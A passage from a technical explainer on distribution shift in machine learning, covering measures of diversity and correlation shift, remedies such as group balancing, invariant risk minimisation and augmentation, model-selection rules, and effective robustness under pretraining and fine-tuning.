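Each measure lies between 0 and 1. If half of the OOD animals stand on snow, which never appears in the training data, and the rest on grass or sand as before, the diversity shift is 0.25. If grass and sand are equally common in both datasets and only their relation to the label changes, the correlation shift equals the change in how often the background correctly predicts the label, so a drop from 90% to 10% gives 0.8. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction.

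Even if we knew the exact correlation shift, we could not determine the pattern from it alone. The correlation shift is 0.25 in every row of the next table, because shape is right on 75% of images in both datasets and the background becomes 25 percentage points less reliable OOD.

| Background right on (ID, OOD) | ID accuracy at w = 0, 0.5, 1 | OOD accuracy at w = 0, 0.5, 1 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
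| 60%, 35% | 75, 67.5, 60 | 75, 55, 35 | Rising |
| 75%, 50% | 75, 75, 75 | 75, 62.5, 50 | Vertical |
| 90%, 65% | 75, 82.5, 90 | 75, 70, 65 | Falling |
| 100%, 75% | 75, 87.5, 100 | 75, 75, 75 | Flat, well above chance |

The rows differ in how the background compares with shape on the ID data and on the OOD data. A measure of only the change captures neither comparison.

To estimate the two shifts on real images, Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict which dataset an example came from, given its image and label. They then compared the distributions of the network's internal features in the two datasets. To check this method, they gradually reversed the relation between colour and label in Colored MNIST, and the estimated correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67. Two standard measures of the distance between distributions barely changed, with earth mover's distance rising from 0.06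 to 0.08 and maximum mean discrepancy from 0.00 to 0.01. When they instead added a new colour unrelated to the label, maximum mean discrepancy rose to 1.00. Ranking shifts by maximum mean discrepancy would therefore place a reversed colour cue among the mildest.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar pair of measures. Their covariate shift compares only the inputs, and for very flexible models it equals the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. Their concept shift is the share of inputs that the two datasets' labelling rules would label differently. This share can depend on which dataset supplies the inputs, and the table gives the larger value.

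| OOD data | Diversity | Correlation | Covariate | Concept | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet v2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | – | – | Rising |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.51 | Rising |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.61 | Nearly all rising |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.54 | Rising or vertical |
| Camera-trap sites | 0.92 | 0.00 | – | – | Flat or cloud |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | – | – | Vertical or falling |

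Among the datasets with little correlation shift, more diversity shift tends to go with less positive transfer. This partly fits Teney's ordering, but the evidence is weak. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error of ±0.80, so we can learn very little from it. Ye and colleagues usually measured the shift from several training sources to one test source, while most of the plots involve a single training source.

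ImageNet v2 is harder to explain. Teney and colleagues use it as their example of the mildest shift, and it has one of the straightest rising lines on record. Yet its estimated correlation shift is almost as large as that of the standard Colored MNIST benchmark, at 0.55. This may be because the estimate uses whatever features best distinguish the two datasets, and image classifiers may hardly rely on them. The new test set also has only ten images per class, so it is hard to estimate how the relation between features and the thousand classes changes.

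Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a diversity or correlation shift does not show how hard it is to generalise. They intend their measures of the two shifts as a guide to which training methods are likely to do well. Several methods that beat ERM overall on datasets with mostly diversity shift did worse than ERM on datasets with mostly correlation shift, and others did the opposite.

The two pairs of measures also disagree. PACS has no measurable correlation shift but a concept shift of 0.54. People would give a drawn dog and a photographed dog the same label, so the true labelling rule has hardly changed. But Zhang and colleagues estimate each dataset's rule with a model trained on that dataset, so if a model trained on photographs fails on sketches, that counts as evidence of a different rule. Their concept shift therefore partly measures the failure to transfer that it is meant to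 explain.

This matters for a theorem in the same paper, which seems to predict falling lines:

OOD error ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − ID error

For DomainNet, the first two terms leave 0.31. A model with no ID errors would have an OOD error rate of at least 31%, and a model with a 10% ID error rate would have an OOD error rate of at least 21%. The highest possible OOD accuracy therefore falls as ID accuracy rises. But below that limit, real models' OOD accuracy can still rise with their ID accuracy, as it does on DomainNet. The limit also depends on the estimated labelling rules. With the rules that people use, the concept shift would be near zero and the theorem would rule out almost nothing.

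### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

Liu and colleagues tested the claim that rising lines depend on the relation between inputs and labels staying the same. They trained 22 kinds of model, with 200 settings each, on tables of census and traffic data. An X-shift changes how common different inputs are, and a Y|X-shift changes how likely each label is for a given input.

To split a drop in accuracy between the two, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It relies on a set of shared inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. In this invented example, a model's error rises from 20% to 30%:

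1. On the ID data, the error is 20%.
2. On the shared inputs with ID labels, it is 22%. The increase of 2 points comes from X-shift.
3. On the shared inputs with OOD labels, it is 29%. The increase of 7 points comes from Y|X-shift.
4. On the OOD data, it is 30%. The last point comes from X-shift.

Y|X-shift therefore accounts for 70% of the drop. The method needs inputs that could plausibly come from either dataset, so it would be hard to apply to photographs and sketches.

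The next table lists the eight shifts for which Liu and colleagues published plots. The drop and its breakdown are for one strong model, and R² measures how well a straight line fits all the models.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
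| Traffic accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The two shifts that mainly change the inputs have the best fits, and one of them causes a larger drop than three of the other six. This supports the idea that the kind of shift matters more than its size, but only weakly. Among the six shifts with a large Y|X part, the taxi data have both the largest Y|X share and the best fit. Across all eight, the rank correlation of R² is nearly the same with the Y|X share (−0.38) as with the size of the drop (−0.33). The researchers also had to construct the shift from younger to older people, because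 they found so few natural shifts that mainly changed the inputs.

The low R² values suggest that the points are widely scattered, since a tight falling line would have a high R². Y|X-shift therefore seems to weaken the relation between ID and OOD accuracy more often than it clearly reverses it.

X-shift does not guarantee a rising line. Miller and colleagues found no clear line on CIFAR-10 for some shifts, including pixel noise, which leaves a photograph's correct label unchanged. A line can also fall without Y|X-shift. In the linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, the shift changed only features unrelated to the true label, and the line fell because the classifiers had memorised wrong labels.

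Y|X-shifts are common in tabular data. Among 169 pairs of datasets with a drop of more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to Y|X-shift in 80% of cases according to their introduction and 87% according to their results. They suggest that tables often leave out variables that affect the label. When they added English-speaking ability to the income data, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They expect such shifts to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what people need to choose the label.

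### One shift, two descriptions

This distinction explains how Teney and colleagues can define OOD data by covariate shift and still attribute the patterns to features whose relation to the label changes. Suppose that 45% of the ID images show cows on grass, 5% cows on sand, 5% camels on grass and 45% camels on sand. In the OOD data, these shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Anyone who sees a whole image can name the animal with certainty in both datasets, so this is a pure covariate shift. For a model that sees only the background, however, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow drops from 90% to 10%, which is a Y|X-shift.

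Whether a shift counts as covariate shift therefore depends on what information the model uses. On images, a falling line may disappear if a network learns to use more of the picture, because one model can in principle be right on both datasets. In the census data, people with the same recorded details can have different chances of a high income in California and Puerto Rico. A model given only those details must make the same prediction in both places, so improving it for one can make it worse for the other. Liu and colleagues warn that this trade-off may be unavoidable unless someone collects the missing variable.

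## Choosing a remedy that adds the missing information

Developers can supply information that the ID data lack by collecting a missing variable, such as English-speaking ability in the census data. There are several other ways to supply it, and the pattern in the plot helps developers judge when they need them.

| Pattern | What to do | Likely effect on ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive transfer | Raise ID accuracy | Rises |
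| Underspecification | Add information that favours the robust feature | Little or none |
| Misspecification | Add the same kinds of information | Falls, unless the model also gets better at using the robust feature |
| No transfer | Collect data from the target source, or change the task | Depends on the new data or task |

When the line rises, ordinary improvements are enough. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained image classifiers using plain ERM with a larger network than most earlier studies used, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Their average OOD accuracy was 67.5% on Office-Home, where every pair of styles gave a rising line, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier result they list, which came from a specialised method.

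### Same remedies, different costs

The same remedies apply to underspecification and misspecification because in both cases, minimizing the average loss on the ID data does not favor the robust feature. The two cases differ in how much ID accuracy a model loses by switching to that feature.

In the vertical case of the cow and camel example, switching from background to shape raises a model's OOD accuracy from 50% to 75% and leaves its ID accuracy at 75%. In the falling case, the same switch raises OOD accuracy from 10% to 75% but lowers ID accuracy from 90% to 75%, because background predicts the label better than shape on the ID data.

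The developer can avoid this loss only if the model also gets better at recognising shapes. Suppose closer photographs let it identify 92% of the animals by shape in both datasets. A model that ignores the background would then score 92% on both, which beats the previous best ID accuracy of 90%. Something similar probably happened on Camelyon17, where methods that incorporated more task knowledge beat the models of Teney and colleagues on both ID and OOD accuracy.

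In practice, a remedy for underspecification can also cost some ID accuracy, for example if it discards training data.

### Balancing the groups

Group balancing removes the correlation between background and label from the training data. Suppose a training set has 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 50 camels on grass and 450 camels on sand. Undersampling keeps 50 random images from each group. The background then predicts the correct label for only half of the remaining 200 images, so using it does not help ERM. However, undersampling discards 800 images from which the model could have learned more about shape. Retraining only the last layer on the balanced images wastes less data, because the earlier layers can still learn from the full dataset.

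In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) compared five ways of training a last layer on the frozen features of a pretrained network. They made many two-class tasks from the CelebA portraits, with 200 to 1,000 training images each. In one kind of task, the model had to say whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and lipstick could be a misleading clue. They also made tasks from MetaShift, a collection of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. All four combinations of class and clue were equally common in the test data. The table gives the average error on the worst group.

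| Method | Treatment of small groups | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Oversampling | Repeats their images | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Logit adjustment | Requires a larger safety margin for them | 53.1% | 40.5% |
| Undersampling | Discards images from the large groups | 49.8% | 40.1% |

Undersampling did best on both collections, but it still misclassified about half of the worst group on CelebA. Oversampling keeps all the data but adds no new images of rare combinations, so it leaves in place the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described, in which the small group lacks the hardest cases. This may explain why oversampling helped less.

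All four alternatives to ERM require the developer to know which clue is misleading and to have a label for it on every training image.

### Training on several environments

A developer who cannot name the spurious feature may still have data from several sources, or environments. If a feature's relation to the label differs between environments, that is evidence that the feature is spurious. ERM pools the data, which hides this evidence. If colour agrees with the label on 90% of one source and 80% of an equally large one, it agrees on 85% of the pool and looks like a strong predictor.

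Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between environments to look for features on which the same final linear classifier is best in all of them. In the regression example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the best coefficients differed between environments only when the model used the by-product X₂, so requiring the same classifier everywhere favours models that don't use X₂.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM on Colored MNIST, training on two of its three domains and testing on the third. IRM averaged 70.2% accuracy and ERM 58.5% when they chose the settings using labelled data from the test domain, but the averages were 51.8% and 52.0% when they chose by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. IRM had therefore produced better models, but they weren't selected when validation used only the training domains. In the hardest of the three tests, the correlation between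 colour and label is reversed in the test domain, so validation on the training domains favours models that use colour.

More environments help only if the link between the unstable features and the label changes across them, as in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, where an extra domain reverses the colour cue. No algorithm can separate stable from unstable features if both look equally stable in training, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats data collection as part of the theorem. Data from ten hospitals that all follow the same misleading routine may therefore be less useful than data from two that don't.

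### Augmentation and built-in invariance

Data augmentation can create the missing variation. In the falling case of the cow and camel example, suppose the developer cuts out the animals in half of the training images and pastes them onto random backgrounds. The background then predicts the label correctly on 90% of the untouched images and 50% of the altered ones, or 70% overall. Shape predicts it correctly on 75%, so ERM now learns to use shape. If the developer altered only a quarter of the images, the background would still be correct on 80%, and ERM would still learn to use it.

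Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal", because the model learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Augmentation helps most when the alterations change the feature that differs between the sources. Wenzel and colleagues found that RandAugment and AugMix, two general-purpose methods that apply random mixtures of standard image changes, raised accuracy overall. The gain was larger on OOD data than on ID data, and larger still when training images were scarce.

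An architecture can also guarantee that a property has no effect. For example, tissue has no natural "up", so a tumour detector should give the same answer when someone rotates the slide. If h is any network and r rotates an image by 90°, the developer can use

f(x) = ¼ · [ h(x) + h(rx) + h(r²x) + h(r³x) ]

Rotating x by 90° only changes the order of the four terms, so f gives exactly the same answer. This holds for every image, whereas augmentation encourages it only on images like those in training. But a built-in invariance is harder to undo if it turns out to be wrong. For example, the same formula would make it impossible to tell a 6 from a 9 in a typeface where one is the other upside down.

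Neither remedy helps much with a shift it was not designed for. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) describes regression models that use either a mathematical function's values or only the ranking of those values. Using rankings builds in an invariance, because any transformation that preserves order leaves them unchanged. In the study's second remedy, the training data also included transformed copies. On functions absent from training, both remedies changed R², but it was negative in all 36 conditions, with medians from −0.94 to −0.16. A negative R² means that always predicting the average would have given smaller errors, so neither remedy produced a useful model.

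### Diverse models and a few labels

A developer who does not know which feature to remove can also train models that rely on different features and use a few OOD labels to choose between them. Choosing the best of the twelve classifiers that Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained on Camelyon17 could add about 13 points to OOD accuracy, but only if someone could tell which one was best.

Choosing the better of two models in a two-class task may take few labels, because exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Suppose two models have OOD accuracies of 82% and 68% and disagree on 30% of the images. The better model alone must be right on 22% of all images and the worse model alone on 8%, so the better model is right in 73% of the disagreements. If the developer labels 11 randomly chosen disagreements and picks the model that is right on most of them, the choice is correct about 95%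 of the time. With 25 labels, it is correct more than 99% of the time. A random sample would need about 80 images to contain 25 disagreements.

The number of labels needed grows quickly as the models get closer in accuracy. If the same two models differed by one percentage point, the developer would need about 2,400 labelled disagreements to pick the better one 95% of the time, though a wrong choice would do little harm. Comparing twelve models takes more labels than comparing two. The images on which models disagree are also unusual, so the developer needs a separate random sample to estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

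If even the best model in a diverse set is close to chance on OOD data, the developer probably faces no transfer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question why a network that has seen only photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and note that the easiest solution in practice would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. The diagnostic in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much to collect. If a new last layer does well on OOD data, a small set may be enough, but if only a fully retrained network does well, the developer will probably need more.

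If developers cannot get labels, changing the task can help. They can merge classes that the model confuses, send difficult images to a person, or ask users for a photograph instead of a drawing.

### Model selection as part of the remedy

A developer who uses one of these remedies and then chooses the final model by ID accuracy can lose the benefit, as with IRM on Colored MNIST. In the falling case of the cow and camel example, suppose the developer keeps only models within one percentage point of the best ID accuracy. These models classify at least 93% of images by background, and none has an OOD accuracy above 15%. The developer discards the model with 75% OOD accuracy because its ID accuracy is 15 points below the best.

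Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a training method as incomplete unless it comes with a selection rule. Their software testbed, DomainBed, offers three:

- **Training-domain validation:** Hold back part of each training source, pool these parts and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation:** For each choice of settings, train one model per source with that source left out, test it on the missing source and average the results. Then retrain with the best settings on all the sources. This assumes that the new source differs from the training sources in much the same way as they differ from each other.
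- **Test-domain validation, or oracle selection:** Choose by accuracy on labelled data from the test source. DomainBed allows only 20 such checks per method and considers only the final version of each network. Its creators use this rule for analysis and do not accept it as a fair way to compare methods.

They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test source, and repeated the whole study three times. The table shows average OOD accuracy.

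| Selection rule | ERM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD both train a network to produce features with similar distributions across image sources. No specialised method beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule, which surprised researchers because dozens of published methods had claimed larger gains.

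Teney and colleagues' objection to the study by Angarano and colleagues applies here too, because training-domain validation discards models that have higher OOD accuracy but lower ID accuracy. DomainBed's oracle results partly address it, because the best specialised method was still only half a point ahead of ERM on average. But this average combines datasets with different patterns. The next table shows how much ERM gained when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz switched from training-domain validation to oracle selection.

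| Dataset | Pattern | Training-domain validation | Oracle | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Rising | 67.5% | 67.1% | −0.4 |
| DomainNet | Nearly all rising | 41.2% | 41.6% | +0.4 |
| VLCS | Rising or vertical | 77.4% | 77.8% | +0.4 |
| PACS | Rising or vertical | 85.7% | 87.1% | +1.4 |
| Camera-trap sites | Flat or cloud | 47.2% | 52.7% | +5.5 |
| Colored MNIST | Misspecification by design | 52.0% | 58.5% | +6.5 |

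ID-based selection loses almost no OOD accuracy where OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, and several points where it doesn't. This match between pattern and loss is approximate, because the patterns for the first five datasets come from networks trained on one source, whereas DomainBed trains on several. The table may also understate the loss, because the oracle rule could not pick a network from earlier in training, when its OOD accuracy may have been higher. The objection therefore applies to some of DomainBed's datasets, but on most of them ID-based selection had little opportunity to go wrong.

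### Validating on a different source

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests each model on an unfamiliar source, but it lowered ERM's average accuracy by 3.2 points compared with training-domain validation. About four fifths of that drop came from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. Reserving one for testing and another for validation leaves one for training, so a method like IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

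Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a more cautious version of this rule. For each test source, Zaveri tried 64 choices of settings and kept the 16 with the highest accuracy on pooled ID validation data. Of those 16, Zaveri chose the one with the best leave-one-out score, defined as the average accuracy on the left-out sources minus the standard deviation of accuracy across them. Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home, then tested it unchanged on the camera-trap sites and the car seats.

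Compared with choosing by pooled ID accuracy alone, the rule changed OOD accuracy by an average of +0.10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It helped on five of the 14 test sources and hurt on nine. The largest gain was 2.7 points at one camera site, and the largest loss was 4.3 points on one car model. As Zaveri intended, all 14 choices had better leave-one-out scores than the choices they replaced, but the improvement usually did not carry over to the new source.

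Zaveri suggests several reasons. The shifts between the training sources may differ from the shift to the new one. The leave-one-out models also learn from one fewer source than the final model, so the final model may need different settings. Random variation adds to the problem because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Wenzel and colleagues had more success with a different use of extra sources. They predicted a network's accuracy on one OOD dataset by averaging its accuracy on the other OOD datasets for the same task. This average was a better predictor than ID accuracy and added information that ID accuracy did not contain. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added much less. They call validation on other OOD datasets the most reliable selection procedure they considered.

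The important difference is probably that Wenzel's group scored the finished network, whereas leave-one-domain-out validation scores substitute networks trained on less data. A developer with several sources can also score the finished network by reserving one whole source for selection and never training on it. The network then cannot learn from that source, which matters most when there are few sources.

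The reserved source must also be broad enough. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a shape and a colour that had each appeared in training but never together. Selecting models by ID accuracy usually worked better than selecting them by accuracy on held-out combinations, but the OOD validation set contained only one combination. Models selected by ID accuracy were still 9.26% below the oracle on average. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), validation on a held-out training domain missed many models with high OOD accuracy.

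No rule for choosing a model can work for every target without some information about that target. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* for versions of a network saved during one training run. Suppose two versions give different answers to the same input. Consider two possible targets that contain only that input, where the correct label is the first version's answer in one target and the second version's answer in the other. A rule that uses only the training sources makes the same choice for both targets, so it must be wrong for at least one.

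The same paper tries to break near-ties using only training sources. Among versions within half a percentage point of the best ID accuracy, it picks the one whose probabilities are most reliable on ID data. Over 360 runs, the probabilities on OOD data improved slightly, but OOD accuracy rose by only 0.21 points (interval −0.06 to +0.50). So more careful use of ID data does not reliably find the model with the highest OOD accuracy among those with similar ID accuracy. Training-domain validation is still the usual choice in some fields, including recognizing human activities from wearable sensors, according to *HAROOD* (2025).

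### Does matching the method to the shift help?

The advice to choose a remedy by pattern assumes that different shifts need different methods. Jiang and Teney tested a related idea by training a program, also called OOD-Chameleon, to choose among the five methods in the table of group-balancing results. It sees a short description of the training set:

- the number of images
- the share of images on which the clue agrees with the class
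- the balance between the classes
- the balance between the values of the clue
- how easy the clue is to read from the network's features, compared with the class.

For the 1,000 cows and camels, the second, third and fourth entries would be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. To produce training examples for the program, Jiang and Teney made 720 tasks from CelebA and ran all five methods on each. They counted a method as suitable if its worst-group error was within five points of the lowest. They then trained a small neural network on 80% of the tasks to predict the suitable methods from a task's description. For a new task, it predicts the suitable methods before anyone trains a model.

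| Choice of method | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Always undersampling | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task, known only afterwards | 44.9% | 36.4% |

The program had a lower worst-group error than any single method, even on MetaShift, which was not used in its training. But always undersampling gives 8.0 points of the program's 10.1-point improvement over ERM on CelebA, and 7.0 of 8.1 on MetaShift, so a good default mattered more here than matching the method to the task. This comparison slightly understates the program's benefit, because a developer would not have known in advance that undersampling was the best default.

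A version of the program built as a decision tree has readable rules. For severe imbalances, it selects logit adjustment if the dataset is small and undersampling otherwise. GroupDRO is useful when there are enough images and the imbalances are fairly large. For mild imbalances, ERM or oversampling is enough.

These rules have a narrow scope. Jiang and Teney built their tasks by resampling existing datasets, with two classes and a clue that takes two values. They leave tests on natural shifts, such as those in WILDS, to future work. The program normally needs labels for the clue, but when they estimated the clue by clustering the network's features, the program chose a suitable method in 73.2% of the CelebA tasks, compared with 75.0% using the true labels. More fundamentally, the description covers only imbalances in the training set, so it doesn't show whether the test data will come from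 a new hospital or have a new drawing style.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. Pretraining and augmentation often gave large gains over ERM, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* also found that the best method varied between benchmarks, and recommends choosing the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to the developer's own problem.

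Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, give more support to using one default remedy. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, many of which combined several shifts, such as a spurious correlation and colours absent from training. A method that helped with one shift tended to help with others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple augmentation did best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods.

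These findings are compatible, because a method can be good for most shifts without being the best for any. It seems sensible to start with augmentation, add group balancing if there are labels for a suspected clue, and try specialised methods only if OOD results are still poor. None of these studies involved choosing a method from the pattern in a plot of ID and OOD accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence for matching remedies to patterns.

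### From a plot to a choice

In this invented case, a developer has chest X-rays from two hospitals and wants to detect pneumonia at a third. Half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia. The developer trains a network five times with different seeds, saves it after every epoch and tests each saved version on 400 labelled images from the third hospital. The five runs give similar results, and in all of them OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. The first three rows of the table show the average of the five runs.

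| Model | Scanner agrees with label | Scanner disagrees | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, epoch 2 | 92% | 72% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| ERM, epoch 5 | 95% | 65% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| ERM, epoch 10 | 97% | 57% | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| New last layer, balanced groups | 90% | 84% | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| Retrained with a fourth hospital | 95% | 91% | 94.6% | 93.0% |

The falling line suggests misspecification. OOD accuracy is far above chance (50%), which rules out the no-transfer case, and the small differences between seeds make underspecification less likely.

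A doctor then mentions that the two training hospitals use portable scanners mainly for very ill patients. As a result, guessing pneumonia for portable scanners and no pneumonia for fixed ones would match the label on 90% of the ID images. The developer splits the held-out ID images by whether this guess matches the label. Between epochs 2 and 10, the network's accuracy rises from 92% to 97% on the images where it matches and falls from 72% to 57% on the rest. The developer can therefore see, without any OOD labels, that the network is learning to recognise the scanner.

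The third hospital uses portable scanners for everyone, so the scanner type matches the label only for patients with pneumonia. OOD accuracy is therefore the average of the two middle columns.

Since the developer knows the scanner type for every training image, group balancing is the easiest remedy to try. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of scanner and diagnosis raises OOD accuracy to 87%, ten points above the ERM network at epoch 10. It also lowers ID accuracy by 3.6 points, so a developer who selected models by their validation accuracy on the training hospitals would have rejected the new model.

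Which model is better depends on where the developer will use it. If a share q of the images comes from the third hospital, the balanced model makes fewer errors overall when

10 · q > 3.6 · (1 − q)

which means when q is more than about 26%. But the developer knows which hospital each image comes from and can simply use the ERM network at the first two hospitals and the balanced model at the third. Before using the balanced model there, the developer should test it on a fresh random sample, because the original 400 images played a part in choosing it. With 200 new images, the 95% interval would extend about five percentage points either way.

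A fourth hospital might assign its scanners without regard to how ill the patients are. Training on its images would make the scanner a less useful clue and give the network more examples for learning what pneumonia looks like. In the last row of the table, the network retrained with these images is the most accurate on both datasets. If the developer can get these images, one model can serve all the hospitals.

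## What more data, pretraining and gentler fine-tuning change

In the X-ray example, more images from the first two hospitals would not have helped the way images from the fourth did, because they would have contained the same link between portable scanners and pneumonia. Teney and colleagues point out that drawing more samples from a biased distribution does not remove the bias. A larger sample contains more cows on sand, but they make up the same small share of it. With noisy labels, more data can even lower OOD accuracy.

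### Effective robustness

As evidence, Teney and colleagues cite work on the image-caption model CLIP. CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points on ImageNet v2, half as much as most ImageNet models. To compare models with different ID accuracies, researchers measure how far each one lies above the usual line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy

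The line comes from ordinary models trained only on the ID data. For ImageNet and ImageNet v2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that behaves much like the probit. One large CLIP model has 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, for which the line predicts 64.7% on ImageNet v2. Its actual accuracy there is 70.5%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points.

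In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this advantage: the size of the training set, its make-up, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss rewards a model for giving matching pairs similar representations.

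To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs with their text and another to predict the photographs' class labels. On most shifts, both networks followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP. CLIP training on YFCC, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, gave 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted test sets. Another network learned first from the YFCC images without text, then from class labels that the researchers found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with effective robustness similar to that of the CLIP network. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering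 accuracy, as mixing in random answers would.

Fang and colleagues ruled out the size of the training data because Miller and colleagues had found that models trained on only part of a dataset stay on the same line as models trained on all of it. The remaining explanation was the make-up of the data.

This supports Teney and colleagues only in part. Ordinary models already form a rising line on these shifts, so the study shows what lifts models above such a line but does not show what would turn a falling line into a rising one. Fang's group attribute the gain to greater diversity, but ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways, and the experiments did not vary diversity alone.

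The amount of data from a new source also matters. Andreassen and colleagues pretrained networks on random fractions of JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The highest effective robustness reached during fine-tuning grew with the amount of JFT data and then levelled off, perhaps because every network had the same number of pretraining steps.

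Language models give a similar result. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' losses on different datasets and tasks. The pretraining data determined the trend relating one loss to another. Model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect on it.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) concludes that pretraining on broad data can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. A network pretrained on images that include snow may recognise a cow in a snowy field even if its fine-tuning images show only grass and sand. But if 90% of those fine-tuning images show each animal on its usual background, using the background still lowers the fine-tuning loss. Broad pretraining is therefore a plausible remedy for no transfer,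 and a much weaker one for misspecification. It also combines well with balancing the fine-tuning data, because a developer who relies on pretraining for extrapolation may need only a small fine-tuning set, which is easier to balance.

### Above the line, and back to it

Andreassen's group tested networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. Networks that started from random weights stayed close to the line throughout. Pretrained networks rose above it, peaked partway through, and then returned to it on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet v2. They kept some effective robustness to the end on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

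A network can lose effective robustness while its OOD accuracy rises. On the fitted line for CIFAR-10.1, an ID accuracy of 90% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 79.5%, and 97% corresponds to 91.8%. Suppose a network has ID and OOD accuracies of 90% and 84% midway through fine-tuning, and 97% and 91.8% at the end. Its effective robustness falls from 4.5 points to zero, but its OOD accuracy rises by almost eight points. In the experiments, both accuracies also rose while effective robustness disappeared. Transfer is positive throughout, but OOD accuracy rises less per point of ID accuracy than it does along the fitted line.

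At their peak, the pretrained networks made different mistakes from ordinary ImageNet models. The ordinary models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images, but the best pretrained network got about a tenth of these right. These networks violate dominance, the first of Mania and Sra's two conditions for a line, because they correctly label many images that more accurate models get wrong.

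The researchers tried to preserve the advantage and failed. In one attempt, they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 to stop the network forgetting what it had learned. At 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the network had 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without the added images, but its effective robustness was no higher.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

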